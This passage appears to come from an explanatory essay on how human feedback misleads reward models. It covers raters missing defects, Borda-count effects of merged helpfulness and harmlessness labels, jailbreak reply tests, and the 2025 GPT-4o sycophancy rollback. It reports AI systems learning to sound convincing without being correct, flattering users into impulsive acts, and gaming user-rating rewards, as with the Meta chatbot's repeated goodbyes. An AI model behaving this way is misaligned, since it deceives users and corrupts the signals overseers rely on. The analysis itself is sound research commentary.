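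The model in training also couldn't see most of the text, because the code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to at most 482. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened ones. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Such a model can't increase its reward by answering correctly, but it can still learn to sound convincing.

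They then repeated the training with the general reward model, the full passages, a newer language model, and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the text.

Some of the original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that many developers also cut long inputs, and that they had deliberately kept the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is reasonable for the raters, but it doesn't justify withholding the text from the model that had to answer the questions. The original paper had also presented the whole setup as standard practice.

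Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so the finding that people approved more of the wrong answers still stands. It shows that training can have this effect when neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth. When the model could read the whole passage, answering correctly became a practical way to earn approval.

The programming result is more reliable. The code also cut off about a third of the problems, and it limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this accounted for most of the effect.

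Another paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), supports part of the original claim. In its experiments, RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured, including paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. The experiment did not measure whether this language caused readers to make more mistakes.

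### Help from AI critics

If raters miss defects, another AI system could point them out. Researchers have tried having models write tests, criticise an output, or debate each other in front of a judge. McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that critiques from language models help catch bugs in code, and Khan and colleagues reported the same year that debates between models lead to more truthful answers. But Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such help have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that would remain after training on raters' approval.

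A critic helps less if it misses the same defects as the rater. Suppose a rater misses half of all faulty programs, a critic misses a fifth, and the rater rejects everything the critic flags. Together they miss one faulty program in ten if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in five if the rater also misses every faulty program that the critic misses. Training could then push the system towards the faults that neither detects.

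The critic also needs training, and if people reward critiques that sound right, it can learn to report convincing faults that don't exist, for the same reason that the reading model learned to invent evidence. Critics are easier to train on planted defects, because the right answer is known, but a critic that finds planted bugs may still miss the kind that survive training. A critic that looks only at the output also can't detect harms that appear after the rating, as some did with the ChatGPT update discussed later.

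Lang and colleagues mention two other options. Developers could pay for complete, expensive checks on some outputs and use quick ratings for the rest. In the CUDA example, checking the commands as well as the log in a few cases would show that the rater doesn't value an installation with hidden errors at 21. Alternatively, the rater could ask the system what it did, but this would help only if the system answered truthfully. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that when the rater can't check the answer.

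## Helpfulness and harmlessness labels merged into one dataset

Raters who can see everything in an output may still disagree because they are answering different questions. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, published in 2022, contains conversations with a chatbot and labels showing which of two replies a rater preferred. Some raters picked the more helpful and honest reply, while others judged which was less harmful. If a user asks which tools will cut down a stop sign, detailed instructions are more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful. A developer who trains one reward model on the whole dataset gives it the conversations and the choices, but not the question each rater was answering.

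Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from such a mixture. They treat the missing question as one kind of hidden context. Let u(a, z) be the value of output a when the hidden context is z. In a comparison between a and b, let O(a, b, z) be 1 if a has the higher value in that context, 0 if b does, and 1/2 if they tie. The reward model never receives z, so its data reflect only an average over contexts, weighted by how common each one is:

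p(a, b) = E_z[O(a, b, z)]

In HH-RLHF, z is the question the rater answered. z can also be the rater's identity, a fact only the rater knows, or a lapse of concentration. Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that an AI judge's scores can carry traits unrelated to the text it judges.

### The reward model as a vote count

The main theorem concerns the Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. An output's Borda count is its average win rate against every output in the pool, with a comparison against itself counting as one half:

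BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all outputs b

The theorem states that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks outputs in exactly this order.

The proof is short. Write r(a) for the learned score and σ(r(a) − r(c)) for the Bradley–Terry probability that a beats c. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one score slightly brings no improvement. Working out that condition gives, for every output a,

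Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over all outputs c. The left side is a's predicted total of wins and the right side is its actual total, so the fitted model gets every total right even if it gets individual match-ups wrong. Every output faces the same list of opponents, and σ rises with its input, so a higher score always means a higher total. Ranking by score and ranking by average win rate are therefore the same thing. (An output that always wins would need an infinite score, so the paper adds a small penalty on large scores. The argument still works.)

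This assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a reward model that can give any output any score. Real datasets often have only one pair of answers per prompt, so the model has to generalise from similar prompts. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) drops the equal-frequency assumption and shows that comparison data determine only how often raters pick one output over another. If no set of scores can reproduce those rates, training finds the closest approximation, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. So a developer's choice of which outputs to compare can also change the scores.

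*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on the theorem to show that if one output is better than another in every hidden context, a reward model trained on the merged data ranks the two correctly. A reply that is both more helpful and less harmful than another will therefore still score higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the ranking matches average value if the hidden context acts like ordinary noise, with the same spread for every output.

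The reward model can rank outputs wrongly when the context affects some outputs more than others, even if the majority is right about every pair. In an example from the paper's proofs, output a is worth 10 to 60% of raters and 0 to the rest, b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and c is worth 2 to everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. Most raters prefer a to b, a to c, and b to c, which matches the order of the averages. But a wins 60% of the time against both b and c, while b wins 40% of the time against a and 90% against c, or 65% on average. The reward model therefore puts b first. Without c, it would have put a first, even though no rater's opinion of a or b would have changed.

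### Student aid

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, or other content. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find other content better by 1 point. For the remaining 20%, the aid information is better by 10 points, because it may determine whether they can afford college.

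| | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid information | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Other content | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

Aid information has the higher average value, but other content wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher. Optimisation then teaches the chatbot to say less about grants. The low-income students recognised the value of aid information and voted for it every time, yet the reward model still learned to prefer the content that helps users less on average.

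The labels record how often an option wins, but not by how much. If the aid information were worth 1,000 points to the minority instead of 10, every label would be the same. Yet the aid information has the higher average value whenever it is worth more than 4 points to the minority. A model fitted by least squares to honest numerical ratings on a common scale would learn the average values and rank the aid information first.

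No method of analysing the choices can solve this in general. Suppose everyone values one answer at 0. In one population, half the users value a second answer at 3 and half at −1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3. The votes split evenly in both populations, but the second answer is better on average in the first and worse in the second. Any method that uses only the votes must give the same ranking for both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the average reward across types of user is the best target for a single system, but that learning it takes extra information about the raters.

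Whether strength of preference should count is partly a political question. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, which is a reasonable goal for a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who fits a reward model in the usual way decides whether strength counts without considering the question.

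### Strength of preference

The student-aid example assumes that people always choose the option they value more. Real raters are inconsistent, especially when they care less, so their inconsistency conveys something about the strength of their preferences. Suppose each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values. High-income users then pick other content 73% of the time, low-income users almost always pick aid information, and other content wins 58% of comparisons instead of 80%. If everyone were ten times less sensitive to differences in value, high-income users would pick other content 52% of the time and low-income users would pick aid information 73% of the time. Other content would then win only 47% of comparisons, and the reward model would rank aid information first. Inconsistency made Goldberg's clinicians less accurate, but here it lets the minority's stronger preference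 affect the ranking.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much can be lost. They define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method delivers, in the worst case. All values lie between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably users choose what they value more. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

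(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5, a user picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, and the bound is 2.5, so for some populations no method would deliver more than about 40% of the achievable value. As β approaches zero, the bound falls to 1, so there is no unavoidable loss, but users this indecisive would have to provide very many labels.

For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice this bound. It can grow exponentially with β when training keeps the system close to its starting model, as it usually does. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes, and its worst case stays close to the bound. These worst cases don't measure how much an actual group of users is losing.

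Asking each user the same question several times would separate weak preferences from strong ones. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, found that ranking AI models by average value requires few repeats in theory. The number of repeats per user and task has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value between two models. But their proof assumes that each repeat is an independent choice, and a person who remembers their first answer will probably give it again. Repeats are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that one Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user across all questions.

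Another approach is to ask raters how strong their preferences are. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two corrections that nearly every rater would approve, one to a spelling mistake and one to dangerous medical advice. Bradley–Terry scores both as equally large improvements. They therefore asked raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. Raters reported that this took 6–10% longer than choosing between the answers. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, though part of that advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model was trained on amounts.

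The raters did not actually pay. Money is also an awkward unit for the student-aid problem, because the students who most need the grant have the least to spend. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by the spread of those amounts, which reduces the effect of wealth but would also shrink the answers of someone who has more at stake in everything. Their theory avoids this problem because its target is the developer's preferences, which makes it unnecessary to compare one person's stakes with another's.

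### Reasons to misreport

Raters who understand the Borda count can gain by lying. Suppose the student-aid pool also contains four useless answers that everyone considers worse than both the aid information and the other content. If everyone votes honestly, the other content's win rates add up to 0.8 + 4 = 4.8, and the aid information's add up to 0.2 + 4 = 4.2. If the low-income users instead claim to prefer every useless answer to the other content, the other content's total falls to 0.8 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.0, and the aid information ranks first.

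That lie happens to raise average value, but the tactic would work just as well for a minority promoting a product or a conspiracy theory. The majority can also retaliate by ranking the useless answers above the aid information. The aid information's total then drops to 1.0, other content wins again, and the labels are very weak evidence of what anyone wants.

Some proposed replacements have the same weakness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to do as well as possible for the worst-off rater. In one example, two raters each get a return of 0.5 if both report honestly, but the first can get 0.75 by misreporting, which leaves the second with 0.375. It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. A paid rater who sees one pair at a time has little reason to vote tactically and no easy way to know which votes would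 help. An organised group of users on a public voting site might have both a reason to vote tactically and a way to know which votes would help.

### Learning a range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each output a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each output, and treats a comparison as a contest between two random draws:

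P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. The other version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced values. In both versions, a wide range suggests that something outside the text affects how good the output is.

In a simulation, outputs were numbered from 0 to 1. Those below 0.8 were worth their own number, and the rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on a coin toss hidden from the model. Standard training followed the Borda count and undervalued the outputs from 0.8 up. The new method correctly gave them wide ranges of possible values.

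A developer can use the ranges to make a system cautious. Suppose a harmful but helpful reply has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A system that compares means would choose the harmful reply. A cautious system could instead compare the value that each has a 99% chance of exceeding, which is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. This is −1.33 for the harmful reply and −0.20 for the refusal, so the cautious system refuses.

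The main experiment tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The researchers took 187 pairs of ChatGPT and Claude replies to such prompts, one safe and one harmful in each pair, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with human raters about which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

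| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
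| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on the merged labels preferred the harmful reply in 47 pairs, a quarter of the total, even though half of its labels were about avoiding harm. The cautious ten-value model reduced this to 25 pairs but lost two points of agreement on helpfulness. The cautious version of the other new model reduced it only to 38, which is weak evidence of an improvement. Without caution, both new models did worse than the standard one.

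The ranges also showed that the labels were a mixture, even though the model was given no information about the conflict between them. In the version with a mean and deviation, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in value for helpfulness labels, 77% for harmlessness labels and 53% for both together.

But the researchers first had to hide which question the raters had been asked. In the original HH-RLHF data, most harmlessness labels belong to prompts that people wrote to provoke bad behaviour, and most helpfulness labels belong to innocent requests, so a reward model could predict from the prompt which question applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite question. When GPT-3.5 used the same question as the human raters, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time, similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its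 raters. The experiment therefore shows what merging does when the text gives no clue to the question. The effect in the original dataset was probably smaller.

The test also used only one fairly small language model, Llama-2-7B, and evaluated only the reward models. Nobody trained a chatbot on the cautious scores to see whether it would resist jailbreaks or find new ways to score well. Caution also doesn't suit the student-aid problem, because aid information matters little to most users and a great deal to a few, and a rule that uses only the bottom of each range leaves out those few.

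A later test on real disagreements was less encouraging. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used two datasets in which three to five people had judged each pair of answers. They found substantial disagreement in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, and attributed over three quarters of it to individual preferences about things like length rather than mistakes. The original mean-and-deviation method was barely better than chance at identifying the contested pairs. It predicted individual raters' preferences only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65% and 68% for a standard model trained on the same labels.

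Part of the problem is that the method draws values for the two answers independently, although the same person judges both, and someone who likes long answers will like both if both are long. Zhang and colleagues' revised version accounts for this. It also learns from ties and from how strongly raters preferred an answer, which plain A-or-B labels cannot record. It matched standard models on accuracy and was somewhat better at spotting disagreement.

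### What an even split means

Suppose raters split evenly between two outputs, A and B. Half may always prefer A and half B, each rater may be choosing almost at random, or they may all consider the outputs equally good and resent having to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous A-or-B labels can distinguish these cases. The difference matters because a developer should personalise the system in the first case, average out the noise in the second, and perhaps ask for more detail in the third.

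Two changes to the format would separate lasting disagreement from forced choices. If each rater answered the same question twice, lasting disagreement would appear where raters repeated their own answers but differed from each other. If raters could also abstain, researchers could see how many had been choosing only because they had to. Saravanan and colleagues tested this approach only on simulated data, where it worked as predicted.

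There is a fourth explanation, which is that one output is much better but few raters noticed. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls such a comparison "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close". In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing an output (the quantity that Bradley–Terry reads as a gap in reward) are

η + β·Δ

where Δ is the real difference in value, β is now how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a habit such as favouring a familiar layout. If η is zero, an even split can mean that Δ is zero or that β is. Even when β is above zero, the labels reveal only the product, so a large difference that raters hardly notice looks the same as a small difference that they examine carefully. The number of labels needed to tell which output is better grows with 1/β², so cutting attention to a tenth requires about a hundred times as many. At zero attention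 no number is enough, as with the simulated hand in front of the camera.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Xing gives an example with three outputs, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to both B and C only 60% of the time, because A's advantages are hard to see, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time, because that difference is obvious. The majority is right about every pair, but A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%, so the reward model learns that B is best. If A's advantage is that it avoids a subtle error, training will favour B, which only looks more careful.

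Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. If each model has a single score, the log-odds of winning must add up. For example, if A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.5, A must lead C by exactly 1. Any mismatch around such a loop is a cycle that no set of scores can represent, even if A still beats C. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where single scores generated the votes and mismatches arose only by chance (p = 0.008).

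The cycles are real but small. Using a single score lost about 0.003 bits of information per vote, some of which was sampling noise, and the evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also mix many people and many kinds of prompt, which can produce cycles even if everyone is fully attentive. So the result is stronger evidence for hidden context in general than for limited attention in particular. Pukdee and colleagues showed in a simulation that collecting more data doesn't remove this kind of error. With 131,072 comparisons, predicted win rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when single scores could represent the preferences, and by 6.6 when they couldn't.

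Information about the size of a difference may be available outside the label. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so it was known how much closer one bar was in every choice. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

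Rating software could easily record these times. They might help distinguish a rater who barely prefers an answer from one who finds the choice obvious, which would recover a little of the lost information about strength of preference. They are less likely to expose hidden defects. People slowed down over the bars because they could see that the choice was close, but a rater who never notices an invented citation has no reason to slow down.

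## The ChatGPT update that users liked and testers doubted

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this unwanted approval-seeking sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. Users who rated these replies could read them in full, but much of the possible harm depended on what the users did afterwards.

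### A reward with several parts

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company trains such updates. Each reply receives a reward that combines several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The weights on these signals shape the resulting model. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and added fresher data, among other things.

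Each of these changes had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and says only that each change may have played a part.

Changes can pass separate tests and still fail together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.05 above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.02. The frank reply leads by 0.03 with one change and by 0.01 with two, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.01. Removing any one change would put the frank reply back ahead, so each could look like the whole cause. OpenAI did not isolate how much of the problem was due to user feedback, and if the changes interacted like this,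 there may be no single correct figure.

It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes them as an ordinary part of its training. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, took the later account to mean that OpenAI had never used them this way before, which surprised him because the company had been collecting them for a couple of years.

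An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of user ratings more cleanly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users would add a heart to a reply from Meta's chatbot. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had. Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety had the same weights in all three.

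| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one in the training data. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who were still typing. Its tone also became more cheerful, while its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts on Meta's chatbot differ from thumbs on ChatGPT, but in this case only the user signal had changed.

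### Why the tests looked good

Before launching the April update, OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, it also gave a small number of users the new model and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The results of both were generally good.

None of the pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, so OpenAI had no measurement that would show whether an update was sycophantic. Still, sycophancy wasn't quite an unmodelled harm, meaning one that no question, rule or metric in the training process covers. Staff had discussed the risk, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's written statement of intended behaviour, discourages it.

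The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because it relied partly on the same ratings used in training. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should get more of them from users. Han and colleagues found that across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of .95 with the change in hearts from real users. They conclude that the score is useful for screening new versions, alongside other checks. This also means that when a model trained on hearts earns more hearts, its developers learn little about whether the replies are good for people.

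### What a thumbs-up can record

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT on Sunday night whether to send a furious email to their manager. ChatGPT praises their courage and tells them to send it, and they click thumbs-up. By the time the manager reads the email on Monday, the user has already labeled the advice as good, and that label will stay the same whatever happens next.

A thoughtful user might try to predict how the manager will react and rate the advice accordingly. In the earlier theory of partly informed raters, the label would then reflect the user's expectation instead of the true result. In that theory's installation log example, the rater's belief about what a silent log means was fixed in advance, but in the email example the reply itself can make the user more confident, so more reassuring advice can earn a higher rating.

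In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere found signs of this in real ratings. They examined over 500,000 conversations with the chatbot Claude that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. All three kinds received thumbs-up more often than average.

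The researchers then looked for evidence that the harm had actually happened. When users had acted against their own values or judgment, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret. When users had come to believe something false, the share was above average. So a thumbs rating can reflect a harm, provided the user recognises it before rating. These comparisons don't prove that the harmful parts caused the approval, since each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

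Experiments support the same conclusion. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes three by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, with 2,405 participants in all. In one, about 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in which they may have been in the wrong, according to KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026). A single exchange with a sycophantic model reduced people's willingness to apologise or resolve a conflict by up to 28%, yet participants trusted and preferred that model. The experiments measured intentions, so they don't show how many apologies people failed to make. Only the participants rated the chatbot, so the ratings left out the views of anyone they may have owed an apology.

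### A warning without a cause

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in sessions it called "vibe checks". Some of them said the April model felt slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

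Like the emergency doctors' admissions, the testers' unease suggested that they knew something without revealing what it was. It was a reason to delay the launch and look for a cause. But engineers could not have used it to decide which reward to change, and they could not have turned it into training labels without knowing which replies were at fault.

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers, but that is easy to say in hindsight. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they object, and the same could be done for testers. OpenAI has not given such a count, so testers may have been just as uneasy about updates that turned out well.

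Testers' warnings can be worth heeding even when most of them are wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 and about 27 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of their 35 warnings, or 23%, are then correct. The earlier rule that an override should be right more than half the time assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Here, delaying the updates that testers feel uneasy about is better whenever a bad launch does more than 27/8, or about 3.4, times as much harm as a needless delay. That is probably true for a product that 500 million people were using each week.

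OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality and deception, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the concerns are qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy and would let some volunteers try certain models early and comment on them directly. Allowing testers to block a release gives weight to a worry that nobody can yet explain. The worry still doesn't enter the learned objective, so the next version will have the same fault unless someone works out what caused it.

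### Agreement and refusals in preference data

Researchers had found a preference for agreement in human feedback well before the April update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 mark which reply in each pair had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness or empathy, and fitted a weighted sum of these marks to the raters' choices. The weighted sum correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

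Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies. In another test, crowdworkers chose between a reply that agreed with a popular misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The test was demanding because the crowdworkers could not look anything up and the researchers had picked the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts at agreeing.

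The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as with thumbs ratings. That is plausible, since people enjoy being told they are right. But the crowdworkers in the misconception test sometimes chose the flattering falsehood even though they were judging replies to someone else. The falsehood probably persuaded them, much as invented evidence persuaded Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

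When the labels favour agreement, the trained model doesn't always become more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the picked replies repeated users' mistakes less often. During reinforcement learning with the same preference model, repeated mistakes became more common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be its only source. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open models at different stages of training. It found that dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models with only basic training on text, but appeared in every model that had gone through later training. That later training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference optimisation, so the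 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

Researchers had thought to look for agreement with the user. Movva and colleagues, whose method finds features without a prepared list, found related ones. In the Community Alignment dataset, replies that put things optimistically and left out criticism were 12 percentage points more likely to be preferred, but on Reddit, people preferred replies that took a critical stance. A developer who merges several datasets may therefore be combining opposite preferences.

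LMArena voters' strong preference against refusals turned out to be a safety problem. In the pairs where the replies differed most on refusal, one reply had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe one. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of cases on a standard safety test, where guessing would score 25%. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that differed most on refusal, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on mathematics or following instructions.

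The votes were enough to locate the problem but not to correct it. Needlessly strict refusals could have produced the same pattern, and reversing the labels would then have made the model worse. The researchers had to read examples and decide that the voters were wrong. Reversing votes also moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the site's ranking scale, so a company that judges its models by public votes adopts the voters' preference. Han and colleagues encountered the same bias, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias.

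### Would a better sample or a longer wait have been enough?

Thumbs ratings may have been adequate, and OpenAI may simply have asked too few people or asked them too soon. The timing offers some support for this explanation, since the small A/B test showed nothing wrong but two days of general use made the problem clear. However, OpenAI attributes the discovery to early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, without saying which of them mattered. A drop in thumbs-up ratings would support the explanation, whereas written complaints would suggest that users needed a way to say what was wrong.

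A larger sample makes an average more precise, but it doesn't help if people approve of the harmful replies. Sampling more conversations on topics where harm is more likely looks more promising. *Who's in Charge?* found potential for the harms it studied in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. An overall average therefore mostly reflects conversations with little potential for these harms. Focusing on relationships would help a reviewer who reads the replies, but not a developer who only counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the flagged conversations received unusually high ratings in every domain.

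In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and, as its first answer, promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* reported that OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also said that OpenAI pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

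Return visits would be a poor check on sycophancy, because people also come back to a chatbot that flatters them. At Meta, new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, with the odds 8% higher for every additional 10 percentage points in that share. A company that judged the heart-trained chatbot by return visits might well have concluded it was an improvement. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals are much harder to model. If someone stops using a chatbot after a month, any of several hundred replies could be responsible, or none.

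Asking people later whether they regret following some advice would work better. The person who sent the furious email could then report the result, and the lower ratings in conversations where users expressed regret suggest that many would. This changes the question as well as the timing, so it is partly a richer format. It would still miss the manager who received the email, as well as people who have adopted a false belief and are happy with it. *Who's in Charge?* found that most users who had acted on such beliefs still expressed belief in them rather than regret.

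The same paper is the most direct statement from researchers at an AI company in 2026 on using such ratings. It says that human feedback is still central to training, although developers now add other material, such as examples generated from written principles. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's own preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgment. Picking the replies that this model scored highest did not make such behaviour much more or less common, so the model was less biased than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest but offered no real protection. The paper recommends training on long-term outcomes for users and using preference models that explicitly reward leaving people in charge of their own decisions.

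Developers could test for sycophancy itself much more simply. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on the same arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, varying only whether the user claimed to like or dislike the text. The assistants' comments became more positive or negative to match. A developer can run this test in an afternoon, without a larger sample, a follow-up survey or user ratings, but must first decide to look for sycophancy. After the rollback, about 18 months after the study appeared, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.

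## Written rules compared with raters' overall judgment

Once OpenAI knew that its April update flattered people, it could write a test for flattery. A developer who can name a consideration can write it into training as a rule and have people or a language model check each reply against it. The reward then no longer depends on whether raters' choices reflect that consideration.

With written rules, the learner doesn't have to infer why raters preferred one reply to another, so it is less likely to learn to favour long or confident replies by mistake. A rule can also have the same weight for every reply, and this kind of consistency helped formulas outperform clinicians. People can read a rule, object to it, and change it by editing the text instead of running a new round of labelling.

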